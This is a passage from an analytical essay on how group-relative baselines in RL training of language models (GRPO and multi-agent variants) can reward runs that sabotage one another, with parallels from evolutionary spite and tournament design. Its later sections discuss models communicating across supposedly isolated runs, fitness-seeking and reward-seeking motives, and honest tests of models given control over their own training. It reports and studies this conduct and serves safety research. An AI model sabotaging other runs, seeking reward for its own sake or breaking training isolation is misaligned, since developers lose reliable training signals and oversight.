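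In a separate test, the model chose among four options with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Samples were compared in groups of two, and both received a bonus if their choices differed. GRPO put all the probability on the best option whether the bonus was 0, 1 or 5, because a bonus given to both samples cancels out of the difference between their rewards.

Team-GRPO credits each sample with what it adds to the group. If $R$ is the total reward of the group and $R_{-i}$ is the total that the other samples would have earned without sample $i$, the advantage is

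$$A_i=R-\frac{G}{G-1}R_{-i}.$$

For the run that filled the disk, this is $7.25-\tfrac{8}{7}\times7=-0.75$, as in the last row of the first table. The difficulty is finding $R_{-i}$. If the reward is a formula that compares pairs of answers, the algorithm can leave one answer out and recalculate. If a judge scores the whole group together, the method needs one more judgment per sample. For runs on a shared disk, the developers would have to repeat the other seven runs without the eighth, or estimate how they would have gone.

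### Three conditions

In the disk example, the number of victims grew with the group. If the act instead does a fixed amount of total damage, its advantage shrinks as the group grows. In a group of eight, a total damage of 0.7 takes 0.1 from each of the seven victims. In a group of 64, the same damage spread over 63 victims takes about 0.011 from each. The baseline then falls by only 0.011, while the run that acts loses 0.05, so the act's advantage is about −0.039. Because the baseline is an average, it falls by the same amount whether one victim loses 0.7 or all 63 share the loss. With these numbers, the act's advantage is zero at 15 runs.

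Larger groups don't help if the damage grows with them. A run that corrupts a file that all the others read may lower each of their rewards by 0.1, whether there are seven others or 63. The corrupting run's advantage is 0.05 in both cases, but the total damage is nine times as large in the larger group.

A group average therefore rewards costly harm under three conditions:

1. The act lowers the reward of at least one other sample.
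2. The algorithm uses that sample's reward to compute the actor's baseline.
3. The baseline falls by more than the act costs.

If $m$ members of the comparison group lose $d$ each, the conditions amount to

$$\frac{m\,d}{G-1}>c.$$

The answers to 17 × 24 don't meet the first condition, since one answer can't change another's reward. Two runs that share a disk but work on different prompts meet the first condition but not the second, because the algorithm compares each run only with other runs on the same prompt. If one run fills the disk, it lowers the other's advantage but doesn't raise its own.

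Suppose 64 runs of the same task are spread evenly over eight machines, and the algorithm compares all 64. If one run lowers the reward of each of the seven other runs on its machine by 0.1, its baseline, the average reward of the other 63 runs, falls by $7\times0.1/63$, or about 0.011. If the algorithm compared each run only with runs on other machines, the baseline wouldn't fall at all.

These conditions describe the average update, so the policy might still not learn the act. It has to produce the act at least occasionally for training to reinforce it. The signal can also be weak. If rewards vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 for other reasons, it takes about 114 samples containing the act, from separate groups of eight, to bring the standard error of their average advantage down to 0.05, the size of the gain. A long training run can easily supply that many if the act is not too rare.

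The conditions apply only to acts with a cost, because training can reinforce selfish harm with any baseline.

### Hamilton's rule and negative relatedness

The inequality $d>c$ is a case of a rule from evolutionary biology. Hamilton's rule says that natural selection favors a social act if

$$-C+RB>0,$$

where $C$ is the cost to the actor, $B$ is the effect on the recipients and $R$ is the relatedness between them. Relatedness compares the recipients' genetic similarity to the actor with that of some reference population. When an act is harmful, $B$ is negative, so a costly harmful act can spread only if $R$ is negative too.

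As Patel and colleagues recount, Hamilton suggested in 1970 that the reference population could be the entire population, including the actor. Everyone else is then slightly less similar to the actor than the average member is, because the actor raises the average by being identical to itself. Take a population of eight in which the others share none of the relevant genes with the actor. The average similarity is 1/8 and the others' similarity is 0, so their relatedness is

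$$R=\frac{0-\tfrac18}{1-\tfrac18}=-\frac17.$$

For a population of size $G$, it is $-1/(G-1)$, which is also the weight a group baseline gives to groupmates' rewards. In the disk example, the total effect on the others is −0.7, so the rule gives $-0.05+(-\tfrac17)(-0.7)=0.05$, which equals $d-c$.

Training selects between tendencies within the policy, such as filling the disk or leaving it alone. If the behavior is sampled independently in each run, the runs are no more alike in this tendency than chance would make them. Sharing the same weights is then not a reason to expect them to help each other, as it would be for clones.

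Patel and colleagues accept the biological formula but dispute its interpretation. They call such harm selfish, as they did with the oversized territories, and show that the term with $-1/(G-1)$ contains a benefit that returns to the actor when its victims compete less. The two ways of counting always give the same answer about whether the act will spread.

*The evolution of environmentally mediated social interactions and posthumous spite* calls harm that lowers the actor's own fitness "strong spite" and harm that raises it "weak spite". In its model, individuals damage the environment that later generations will live in, reducing their own fitness and without regard to who the victims are. Strong spite can evolve in this model even in local populations of 50. A group baseline would not reward this kind of damage, because it averages rewards only from the run's own group. A run that left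 a corrupted disk for the next day's runs would not lower that average.

#### Small populations

Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a rare alternative cannot spread in a population where everyone else uses that strategy. *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size* (Schaffer, 1988) extended this idea from infinite to finite populations. In a finite population, stable behavior serves both to raise an individual's own payoff and to lower its competitors' payoffs. The second effect is stronger in smaller populations.

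In *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies*, Ireland (2006) distinguishes the players an individual can affect from those it is compared with. In one of his examples, four players form two pairs, and all of them use a strategy that earns 2. One player then switches to a strategy that earns −1 and leaves its partner with −10, while the other pair still earns 2 each. The three players who kept the old strategy now average −2, so the player who switched is ahead and the new strategy can spread. Switching lowers that player's own payoff by 3, but its partner's loss of 12 lowers the average of the other three by 4.

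Ireland doubts that anyone would copy a player who has just gone bankrupt, so he considers a version in which a new strategy can spread only if its user doesn't make a loss. GRPO has no such minimum, so a run with a very low reward still gets a positive advantage if the others did worse. Adding a minimum would not have prevented the act in the disk example, since a reward of 0.95 would exceed almost any minimum.

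Gardner and West point out that earlier models predicting spite often relied on an unstated assumption that competition was local. A group baseline makes competition local by design. If a batch has 1,000 prompts with eight samples each, a sample's advantage depends on the seven other samples for its prompt and not on the 7,992 samples for other prompts.

Hamilton thought that harmful traits of this kind would rarely appear in nature, because very small populations tend to die out. Training has no comparable safeguard, because the developers choose the group size and the algorithm draws a new group of eight at every step, however badly the last one did.

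### Selection on payoff differences

In the standard replicator equation, a type spreads if its payoff is above the population average. Morgan and Steiglitz (2003), in *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation*, replaced this with a rule based on individual encounters. If a type $i$ individual gets $a_{ij}$ when it meets type $j$, and type $j$ gets $a_{ji}$, the share of type $i$ changes at the rate

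$$\dot x_i=x_i\sum_j x_j\,(a_{ij}-a_{ji}).$$

Under this rule, a type can spread by doing better than the individuals it meets, even if it does worse than the population as a whole.

The Hawk–Dove game, in which two animals compete for a resource worth 1, illustrates the difference. Two Doves share the resource and get 0.5 each. A Hawk that meets a Dove takes all of it. Two Hawks fight, which reduces their combined payoff by 2, so each gets −0.5 on average. The standard equation leads to equal numbers of Hawks and Doves. If there are more Hawks than that, they fight each other so often that Doves do better.

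Under the rule based on differences, Hawks take over completely. When 90% of the population are Hawks, a Hawk earns −0.35 on average and a Dove earns 0.05. Hawks still spread because they get 1 and Doves get 0 whenever the two meet, while encounters between two Hawks don't change either type's share of the population. Once the Doves are gone, everyone averages −0.5, whereas a population of only Doves would average 0.5.

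In a group of two with a leave-one-out baseline, a sample's advantage is likewise its own reward minus its groupmate's, and averaging over possible groupmates gives the sum in Morgan and Steiglitz's equation. They also studied a mixture of the two rules, which replaces $a_{ij}-a_{ji}$ with $a_{ij}-s\,a_{ji}$ and scales down the average payoff in the equation to match. The number $s$ ($\alpha$ in their notation) runs from 0 for the standard equation to 1 for pure differences. In simulations with 1,000 animals, a resource worth 0.4 and a fighting penalty of 0.6, the number of Hawks settled at 667 for $s=0$, 815 for $s=0.1$ and 1,000 for $s=0.2$.

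These values of $s$ correspond to group sizes in training. If each sample's reward is its average payoff against all its groupmates, the group baseline gives $s=1/(G-1)$. Groups of 11 would settle at about 81% Hawks, and groups of six or fewer would end up with only Hawks.

Christian Hilbe reached the same relationship in 2011 from biology. Karev (2024), in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?*, restates his result for a very large population whose members interact and reproduce in random groups of size $N$. The standard replicator equation still applies if we replace each payoff $a_{ij}$ with

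$$a_{ij}-\frac{a_{ij}+a_{ji}}{N}=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)\Big(a_{ij}-\frac{a_{ji}}{N-1}\Big).$$

The factor in front also appears when GRPO counts a sample in its own average, and the second bracket contains the weight from the group baseline. Replicator equations therefore predict spite in training when selection happens in small groups whose members affect each other's payoffs. When samples are isolated, $a_{ji}$ doesn't depend on $i$, and the extra term doesn't affect which type spreads.

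### Relative pay and sabotage

Employers face a similar choice when they decide whether to pay people for their own output or for how it compares with their colleagues'. Suppose two salespeople would sell 100 and 90 units in a normal year, and a recession cuts each person's sales by 30. They now sell 70 and 60, but the difference is still 10. In the early 1980s, Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen, and separately Bengt Holmström, analyzed how relative pay can filter out luck that affects all workers alike.

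The same thing happens in training when runs encounter the same faults. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to handle customer requests with simulated office tools that sometimes failed. In one version, each run in a group had its own random failure schedule. In the other, all runs in a group shared one schedule, so a given request to a given tool failed for all of them or for none. If failures add 0.15 to the variance of the reward and the policy's own choices add 0.10, the difference between two rewards has a variance of 0.5 with separate schedules and 0.2 with a shared one.

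The model trained with shared schedules succeeded on 5.1 percentage points more of the final tests, averaged over three pairs of training runs, and did better in every pair. It did not meet Sakib's preregistered criterion for faster learning, and whether sharing schedules helps learning remains uncertain. Sakib also gives an example in which sharing makes the gradient noisier.

When runs share a schedule, each run's reward rises and falls with its baseline. Sakib proves that the leave-one-out baseline still leaves the expected update unchanged, because no run causes the failures. The baseline proof requires only that the policy's choice of answer doesn't affect the baseline, so the baseline can be correlated with the reward.

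In 1989, Lazear pointed out that relative pay gives colleagues a reason to sabotage one another if they have access to each other's work. A salesperson might hide a colleague's customer list for the same reason that the student graded on a curve hid the textbook.

In an experiment published in 2010, Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Matthews and John Schirm had participants prepare letters for mailing and assess each other's output. A prize for the best performance increased effort only when participants could not sabotage one another. When they could, they sabotaged each other more often under the prize than when they earned a fixed amount per letter, and they worked less because they expected to be sabotaged.

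Harming competitors can also benefit people outside the contest. Ireland applies relative payoffs to firms that choose how much to produce. Producing another unit lowers the market price, which can reduce a firm's own profit but reduces its competitors' profits more. Suppose each market has two firms, and a 1% higher price reduces demand by 1%. If firms compare their profits with those of a very large number of firms elsewhere, half of the price they settle on is profit. If there are only two such markets, the share falls to a third. If the two firms compare themselves only with each other, it falls to zero, so they lose their profits and their customers pay less.

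### Ranking entrants against those they never play

Competitions between computer programs have the same problem when the programs play each other. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld considers tournaments of the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. He imagines a program that can occasionally take 100 points away from its opponent undetected. If the organizers paid each entrant in proportion to its points, the program would gain nothing by doing this. If they rewarded high rank instead, the program might overtake its opponent, so it would be worth giving up a few of its own points for the chance to take away the opponent's.

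His solution is to divide the entrants at random into groups A and B. Programs in A play only against programs in B, but the organizers rank each program only against others in its own group. A program can no longer improve its rank by lowering an opponent's score. The programs still interact, so the first condition holds, but the second does not.

Splitting the entrants into two groups gives less information about each program. With 40 entrants, each program has 39 opponents if everyone plays everyone, but only 20 with two groups of 20 (Oesterheld says 19), so chance plays a larger part in the ranking. This loss matters less in large tournaments, but so does the incentive to harm a random opponent, who is less likely to be a close rival. The incentive still matters in a large tournament if there are only two serious contenders and they can recognize each other.

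Oesterheld guesses that spite has had little effect on the simple tournaments held so far, because they offer entrants few ways to hurt an opponent without losing much themselves. He also warns that the split fails if outsiders combine the two rankings and treat the overall leader as the real winner, because entrants would again have a reason to lower their opponents' scores.

In training, the corresponding remedy is to compare a run only with runs that it cannot affect. Runs on separate machines may have different luck, which would remove the main benefit of comparison, but software can give them the same conditions. Sakib's runs encountered the same failures in separate copies of the simulated office, so the comparison could filter out shared luck without letting one run damage another's work. This separation is harder for salespeople, because the colleagues who face the same local market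 are often the ones whose customer lists are within reach.

Separating samples is harder when the task requires several agents to work together. *s$^3$* (2026) compares teams that work independently on the same problem and gives every member of a team the same advantage, so a member can't improve its standing within the team by harming a teammate.

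## How groups are formed when several agents are trained together

Agents that work on the same task have to affect each other, so developers can't rule out harm by keeping them apart. But developers can choose which rewards go into each agent's baseline. The behavior a training design favors depends on both which agents can change one another's rewards and which agents' rewards the algorithm compares.

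In a team of two agents, a coder writes a program and a tester writes tests for it. The developers run the team eight times on the same problem, with separate files for each run. In one run, the tester buries its test results in pages of useless comments. Writing them lowers the tester's reward by 0.05, and reading them lowers the coder's by 0.1. This is spite, and its effect on the tester's advantage depends on the training design. The last row of the table shows a game between two opponents for contrast.

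| The agent interacts with | The algorithm compares it with | Reward used | Change in advantage | Conduct favored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its teammate | The same role in the other runs | Its own | −0.05 | Raising its own reward, whatever that does to the teammate |
| Its teammate | The other runs of the team | The team's total | −0.15 | Raising the team's total |
| Its teammate | All 15 other agents in the eight runs | Its own | −0.04 | Raising its own reward, with a slight premium on lowering the teammate's |
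| Its teammate | That same teammate | Its own | +0.05 | Finishing ahead of the teammate, even at a cost |
| Its opponent | The same role in other games | Win or loss | No such act exists | Beating the opponent |

In this example, only a direct comparison between teammates reinforces the useless comments. However, training each agent on its own reward can still reinforce behavior that benefits that agent but harms the team. If the comments raised the tester's reward by 0.05 instead of lowering it, a comparison with other testers would reinforce them, even though the coder would lose more than the tester gained. If the reward were the team's total, the comments would lower the advantage by 0.05.

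### Many runs of the same team

The usual design compares separate runs. *DecArena* (2026), which tests teams of agents that have no central coordinator, trains on groups of eight complete runs of the same task. Training makes decisions from the more successful runs more likely and those from the poorer runs less likely.

The baseline proof still applies when agents within a run influence each other, because the tester's actions in one run can't affect the other seven runs. Subtracting the average reward of those seven therefore doesn't change the goal of training, which is to maximize expected reward.

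Whose reward that is makes a large difference. Suppose the coder and the tester use the same weights, make the moves $a_1$ and $a_2$, and earn the rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. If each agent learns from its own reward, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_1\nabla\log\pi(a_1)+r_2\nabla\log\pi(a_2)\big].$$

If both learn from the total, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_1+r_2)\,(\nabla\log\pi(a_1)+\nabla\log\pi(a_2))\big],$$

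which is the gradient of the team's expected reward. The first formula leaves out the terms $r_2\nabla\log\pi(a_1)$ and $r_1\nabla\log\pi(a_2)$, which carry the effect of each agent's moves on its teammate. Training on individual rewards is therefore indifferent to a teammate's losses and gains. It gives no reason to cause a loss at one's own expense, and no reason to prevent one either.

Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization (MAGRPO) runs the whole team several times and gives each run one shared reward. According to *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026), every agent in a run then gets the same normalized advantage. If a coder and a tester earn 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 in three runs, the mean is 0.7, so before normalization both agents get an advantage of 0.2 for the first run and −0.1 for each of the others. As with the teams in *s$^3$*, the tester can't get a higher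 advantage than the coder from the same run.

The drawback is that the advantage doesn't separate one agent's contribution from another's. If the tester did nothing in the best run while the coder solved the problem alone, training still makes the tester's idleness more likely. This evens out over many runs, since idleness doesn't raise the team's reward, but the noise slows learning. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a comparison of MAGRPO with two methods that use critics. All three performed about equally on short tasks with frequent rewards. On long tasks with rare rewards, the method whose critic used the histories of all the agents did considerably better.

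### One average for agents with different jobs

A shared reward can also make training unstable. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) traces this instability to how GRPO normalizes rewards. Ordinary GRPO computes one mean and one standard deviation from all the runs and uses them for every agent, but some agents act in only some of the runs. In one of the paper's systems, a verifier decides whether there is enough evidence to answer a question. If there isn't, it calls a search agent. Once there is, an answer agent writes the reply.

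Suppose seven of eight runs succeed and earn 1, and the other earns 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The verifier called the search agent in only two runs, one that succeeded and the one that failed. The search agent's advantages are then 0.38 for the success and −2.65 for the failure, which do not sum to zero.

Let $\mu$ and $\sigma$ be the mean and standard deviation over all runs, and let $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ be the same quantities over the steps where agent $k$ acts. Feng and colleagues show that the average squared size of the agent's gradient contains the factor

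$$\frac{\sigma_k^2+(\mu_k-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2},$$

apart from a correction that they find is usually small. For the search agent, this is $(0.25+0.14)/0.11$, or about 3.6, so its gradients are typically 1.9 times as large as they would be with a factor of 1. By the baseline proof, the misplaced mean doesn't change what the agent learns on average, but a few very large updates can still ruin a training run.

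The remedy in *Dr. MAS* is to normalize each agent's advantages with its own statistics:

$$A_{i,k}=\frac{R_i-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $R_i$ is the shared reward of run $i$. The search agent's advantages become 1 and −1, and the factor becomes exactly 1. A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), describes this as normalizing within each run. That would leave no signal, because all the agents in a run have the same reward. The statistics come from many runs, and neither ordinary GRPO nor *Dr. MAS* sets teammates against each other.

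Feng and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and on questions that require searching, using two model sizes for each and both shared and separate weights. The most striking result came from a search team built from Qwen2.5-7B with separate weights. Under ordinary GRPO, the team learned never to call the search agent, and its average accuracy was 28.0%, compared with 42.1% for a single agent trained the same way. With *Dr. MAS*, the team reached 43.8%. The verifier had nothing to gain from shutting out the search agent, because the two always received the same reward.

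The gains elsewhere were smaller, between 1.1 and 2.4 percentage points in the other search settings and between 2.2 and 4.5 in mathematics. The headline improvements of 15.2% for search and 5.6% for mathematics are relative, and correspond to 5.3 and 3.2 percentage points. About three quarters of the search improvement comes from the one team that had stopped searching.

### Comparing moves from the same position

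In *Stronger-MAS*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) object to comparing separate runs at all. After the first turn, each run has its own history, so the coder in one run is repairing a different program from the coder in another. If the algorithm compared only answers to identical prompts, every group after the first turn would contain a single sample. *MAS-OPD* (2026) raises the same concern about using ordinary GRPO for teams.

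Their method, AT-GRPO, forms a new comparison group for each agent at each turn ("AT" stands for agent and turn):

1. The agent whose turn it is writes four candidate moves from the same position.
2. A grader scores all four, and the algorithm computes their advantages as GRPO does.
3. The run continues with the highest-scoring candidate and discards the others.
4. The next agent repeats these steps from the new position.

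Only one of the four sampled candidates enters the run, so the candidates do not interact with each other. The agents do interact, but the algorithm never compares one agent with another.

Each candidate's reward is the sum of a team reward and a reward for the agent's own job. For a coder and a tester, the team reward is the share of a fixed set of tests that the coder's program passes. The tester's own reward is the share of its tests that a correct reference program passes. A tester that wrote wrong tests to make the coder fail would lose reward, but it could still earn reward by writing trivial tests, since the reference program passes those. The algorithm uses only the reward for the current turn, so a test that helps the coder find a bug one turn later may earn the tester nothing.

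Zhao and colleagues report that success on planning tasks rose from 14–47% to 96–99.5%, but this compares a trained team with a trained single agent. The effect of the grouping shows only when the same team also trains with ordinary GRPO. With Qwen3-8B, the success rates in percent were:

| Task | Untrained team | Ordinary GRPO | AT-GRPO, shared weights | AT-GRPO, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
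| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 16.0 | 30.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Plan-Path (finding a route on a grid) | 71.0 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 96.0 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 17.6 | 10.3 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.6 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 57.0 |

AT-GRPO had a very large effect on Sokoban and none on Plan-Path. On CodeContests, it mainly avoided the damage that ordinary GRPO did.

Zhao and colleagues blame that damage on a biased baseline, which averages over runs with different histories. But the other runs' rewards don't depend on what the agent does in its own run, so subtracting their mean adds noise without biasing the average update. For example, a coder that starts its second turn with a hopeless program will probably get a negative advantage whatever it writes, and dividing by the standard deviation can make this worse. AT-GRPO also lets each run continue from the best of four moves,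 so the agents train on better positions. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of these better positions from the effect of the comparison groups.

The agents learned to work together. In a Plan-Path team built from the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, where each agent had its own weights, swapping the two trained agents' roles reduced success from 96% to 6%. Agents trained alone and then combined into a team reached 16%.

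### Rivalry that comes from the game

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models on zero-sum games. A single policy played both sides of tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker, and a negotiation game. The winner got a reward of 1 and the loser −1, or both got 0 for a draw.

The baseline is a running average of past rewards, kept separately for each game and role. Suppose the player who moves first in tic-tac-toe averages 0.2 and the other averages −0.2. If the first player wins, the advantages are 0.8 and −0.8. If the second player wins, they are larger, at −1.2 and 1.2, because that result is more surprising.

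The opponent's reward in the current game doesn't enter the baseline. A move that traps the opponent earns reward because the rules give the winner 1, and it would earn the same reward without a baseline. Even comparing the two players directly would only double every advantage, because the difference between rewards of $R$ and $-R$ is $2R$. Spite, which would mean lowering the opponent's reward without raising one's own, is impossible here, as it is for the countdown answers scored in pairs.

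The algorithm includes the new reward in the running average before subtracting that average from the reward. This only makes the step shorter, as it does when GRPO counts a sample in its own average.

Without role-specific baselines, the models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps. With these baselines, training on all three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight reasoning tests from 34.0% to 44.5%, even though the tests involved no opponent. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its score only to 39.7%.

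### Agon: a bonus when the rival fails

*Agon* (Beliaev, 2026) makes one model's reward depend on whether a rival solved the same problem. The two models are small sets of extra weights added to the same frozen base model. One, the drafter, writes eight solutions. The other, the challenger, reads a summary of each draft that omits the final answer and writes its own solution. The models swap roles at every training step.

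Apart from a small term for correct formatting, the challenger's reward is

$$R=2c_b+c_b(1-c_a),$$

where $c_b$ is 1 if the challenger is right and $c_a$ is 1 if the draft is right. The challenger gets 3 points for solving a problem that the draft got wrong, 2 if both are right, and nothing if it is wrong itself. The drafter's reward has no term for the rival.

The challenger would gain if the draft failed, but it can't cause that because the draft is finished before the challenger begins. The drafter could mislead the challenger with its summary, but it has no incentive to do so. The algorithm compares the eight drafts only with each other, and the challenger's result affects neither their rewards nor their baseline. Misleading the challenger also earns nothing after the roles swap, because there is a new problem and a new comparison group.

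A small change to the reward could encourage sabotage. If the drafter also got a point for being right when the challenger was wrong, it could give the grader the correct answer and the challenger a garbled summary. This would be selfish harm, because it would raise the drafter's own reward.

Beliaev also tested a reward that looks more like a contest. It replaces the bonus with the difference between the two results:

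$$R=2c_b+(c_b-c_a)=3c_b-c_a.$$

The challenger can't affect $c_a$, so subtracting it acts as a baseline and doesn't change the challenger's goal. On 300 hard mathematics problems, this version solved 49%, compared with 46% when the reward ignored the rival. Chance could easily explain that difference. The version with the bonus solved 61%.

The bonus has an effect because it multiplies the challenger's own success, which gives more weight to right answers that follow a wrong draft. Beliaev notes that the improvement may therefore come from emphasizing difficult cases rather than from competition itself. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because each figure comes from a single training run and Beliaev saw the test results before choosing the better of the two orders in which the trained models could work.

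### Kimi against its twin

None of these systems subtracts one player's reward from that of another player in the same game. A 2026 experiment with Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, does. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes 32 short scenarios, such as one in which two market vendors each decide whether to keep or slash their price. Each prompt tells the model that the other player is another instance of itself reading the same text.

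In the basic version, a player that cooperates loses 1 point and its twin gains 2. The player's payoff is $-x+2y$, where $x$ is 1 if the player cooperates and 0 if it defects, and $y$ is the same for its twin. Each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it loses 1 point and the defector gets 2. In some scenarios, the defector would get 10 instead.

For each prompt, the algorithm sampled 16 answers. It scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15, then subtracted the group average to get the advantage, without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose 12 answers cooperate and four defect. A cooperator gets 1 from each of the 11 other cooperators and loses 1 to each of the four defectors, for an average of $(11-4)/15$, or 0.47. A defector gets 2 from each of the 12 cooperators and nothing from the other defectors, for an average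 of 1.60. The group average is 0.75, so cooperators have an advantage of −0.28 and defectors have an advantage of 0.85.

Playing every answer against every other reduces the influence of chance. If a group of two cooperators and two defectors is instead split into random pairs, a third of the possible pairings match the cooperators with each other and the defectors with each other. The cooperators then have the higher payoffs, and that step reinforces cooperation. In the other two thirds, each cooperator meets a defector and scores 3 points less. The defectors' average lead over all pairings is 5/3 points, the same as when all four play each other.

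Training converged after 70 steps. Defection became more common and the average payoff fell. One reader commented that rewarding models for doing better than their peers would of course make them defect, and even try to hurt their peers.

Most of this explanation is inconsistent with the payoffs. If one answer switches from cooperating to defecting while the other 15 stay the same, it saves 1 point in every pairing, so its reward rises by 1. Each of the others loses 2 points in one of its 15 pairings, so its reward falls by 2/15, or about 0.13. The defecting answer's advantage over the others rises by 1.13, and only the 0.13 comes from comparing players of the same game. With a critic, the advantage would still rise by 1. Defection is selfish because it raises the defector's reward while lowering the twin's.

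The average payoff fell for a different reason. Each answer's update counts only that answer's own payoff and treats the other answers as given, so it leaves out the benefit of cooperation to the twin, which corresponds to the missing terms in the formula for the coder and the tester. A policy that cooperates with probability $p$ has an average payoff of $-p+2p=p$ against itself, so it would do best by always cooperating. If the reward were the pair's total payoff, measured against other pairs, cooperating would add $-1+2=1$ point and training would favor it.

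The experiment still comes close to rewarding spite. It meets the first two of the three conditions for rewarding harm that also lowers the player's own reward, because the samples affect one another's rewards and those rewards go into the baseline. But it doesn't include a move that does such harm. Suppose a third move gave the player 0.1 points less than defecting and took 2 more points from its twin. In a group of 16, choosing it over defection would change the advantage by $-0.1+0.13=0.03$, so training would weakly favor it. In a group of two, the change would be $-0.1+2=1.9$.

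Grading each answer against a separate group, as in Oesterheld's split pool of tournament entrants, would remove this reward for spite but not the incentive to defect. The experimenters considered such a design and expected it to affect the speed and stability of learning but not the outcome.

The training also changed what Kimi said about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Causal decision theory judges an act only by what it causes, so it recommends defecting against a twin whose choice one can't influence. When the experimenters asked which theory is correct, the trained model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory. On a separate set of 130 questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with a competing theory to agreeing only with causal decision theory, and two moved the other way. These questions measure a model's views on how to choose, not whether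 it prefers that a rival lose. The experimenters chose simple scenarios to make the effect easy to observe, and they think developers are very unlikely to train models on such direct copies of the twin dilemma.

### When isolation fails

Comparing runs is safe only if they are separate. If runs in the same comparison group can reach one another, the conditions may exist for training to reward a run for harming the others even when this lowers its own reward, though the developers never intended any interaction. Contact can also lead to cooperation. Suppose one run shares a partial solution and gets something useful in return, raising its own reward by 0.2 and every other run's by 0.1. Its advantage rises by 0.1, so training reinforces the exchange. If sharing instead slightly lowered the run's own reward, comparison with the group average would discourage it, as it does other help that lowers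 the helper's reward. Rewarding the combined result of all the runs, with a baseline from outside the group, would favor sharing in both cases.

OpenAI reported in August 2026 that models had sometimes communicated and collaborated across training runs that were meant to be independent. One conjecture is that the models learned to do this from earlier training with shared team rewards.

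## Whether a model could learn to want to outscore other samples

Even if no update rewards spite, a model might still come out of training wanting to beat other samples. The mathematics of advantages describes which answers become more likely, not why the trained model gives them. The reason matters in situations that training didn't include. In the exam with separate rooms, a student who wants high marks and a student who wants to come top of the class both study hard, but they may behave differently once the lecturer opens the doors and they can interact.

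A motive here means whatever explains a model's choices across situations, including new ones. The word implies nothing about feelings.

### Reward and what a model aims at

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that a model doesn't come to want reward just because training selects for it. In one example, a person presses a reward button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. At those moments the AI is probably computing things about trash, so the update strengthens its tendency to find trash and pick it up. If the AI wasn't thinking about the button, the update can't strengthen thoughts about it.

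Training that selects for reward also selects for everything that correlates with reward. If the rewarded goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Turner adds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at it.

The same argument applies to rank. When the policy correctly multiplies 17 × 24 and writes 408, its answer may score above the group's average, but the computation doesn't have to refer to the other three answers.

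Turner limits the argument to methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, a family that includes GRPO, and leaves open how it would change if training started from a pretrained language model. Such a model's pretraining data includes text about rewards and graders, and quite possibly about GRPO. If the model sometimes reasons about its grader while solving a problem, a positive advantage can strengthen that reasoning too. Turner describes a similar process in a person who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be.

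### Fitness-seeking

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from an AI safety research organization, makes the case that models may come to pursue reward or something close to it. "Fitness" is the degree to which training favors a pattern of behavior, and a fitness-seeker aims at that or at one of its immediate causes. The essay describes three main types:

- A *reward-on-the-episode seeker* wants a high reward for the current episode, meaning all the actions that share one reward.
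- A *return-on-the-action seeker* cares only about the rewards that follow its current action, because in basic policy-gradient training those determine how strongly the update reinforces that action. If the only reward comes at the end of a run, it behaves exactly like a reward-on-the-episode seeker.
- A *deployment influence seeker* wants to shape what the model does after release, and will give up reward for that if necessary.

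The essay proposes detecting some of these motives with "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model control over its own training in an isolated container. If a reward-on-the-episode seeker believed the offer, it would set its reward to the maximum, while an influence seeker would hold back so that the developers would keep it. A model that wanted to outscore other samples would probably also choose the maximum, so this test wouldn't distinguish it from an ordinary reward-seeker.

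Redwood considers such motives plausible because "get a high reward" is a simple goal that applies to every task. A model with some long-term goal could also score well, but it would need extra reasoning to conclude that scoring well serves that goal. That reasoning may weaken if training never makes use of it. Redwood doesn't think fitness-seeking is certain to arise, and expects real motives to be mixed. Redwood Research's later essay *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls its own analysis inherently speculative.

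The appendix to *Fitness-Seekers* briefly describes models that want their reward to be high compared with other runs on the same input, and suggests that GRPO would select for a run that found a way to sabotage the others. That is correct if the runs interact and the sabotage lowers the run's own reward by less than it lowers the baseline.

The appendix also suggests that training with a critic might select for samples that harm other runs on similar prompts. This seems less likely. The critic would learn from the damaged rewards to predict lower rewards on those prompts, which would raise the advantage of every later sample there, whether or not it contained sabotage. Training would favor sabotage through this effect only if the critic learned from the damaged rewards before the algorithm used it to compute the sabotaging sample's own advantage.

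A copy of a model harming another copy isn't enough to show that it wants to outscore the other. Redwood Research expects a reward-seeking copy to report another copy's misconduct readily if reporting earns a reward. That copy would be acting for its own reward, whereas a copy that wanted to finish ahead might report the other even if doing so slightly reduced its own reward.

Redwood's point about unused reasoning counts somewhat against a relative motive in isolated samples. A model that wanted to beat its group would have to work out each time that it should raise its own score, a step that a model wanting a high score could skip.

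### Measurements of reward-seeking

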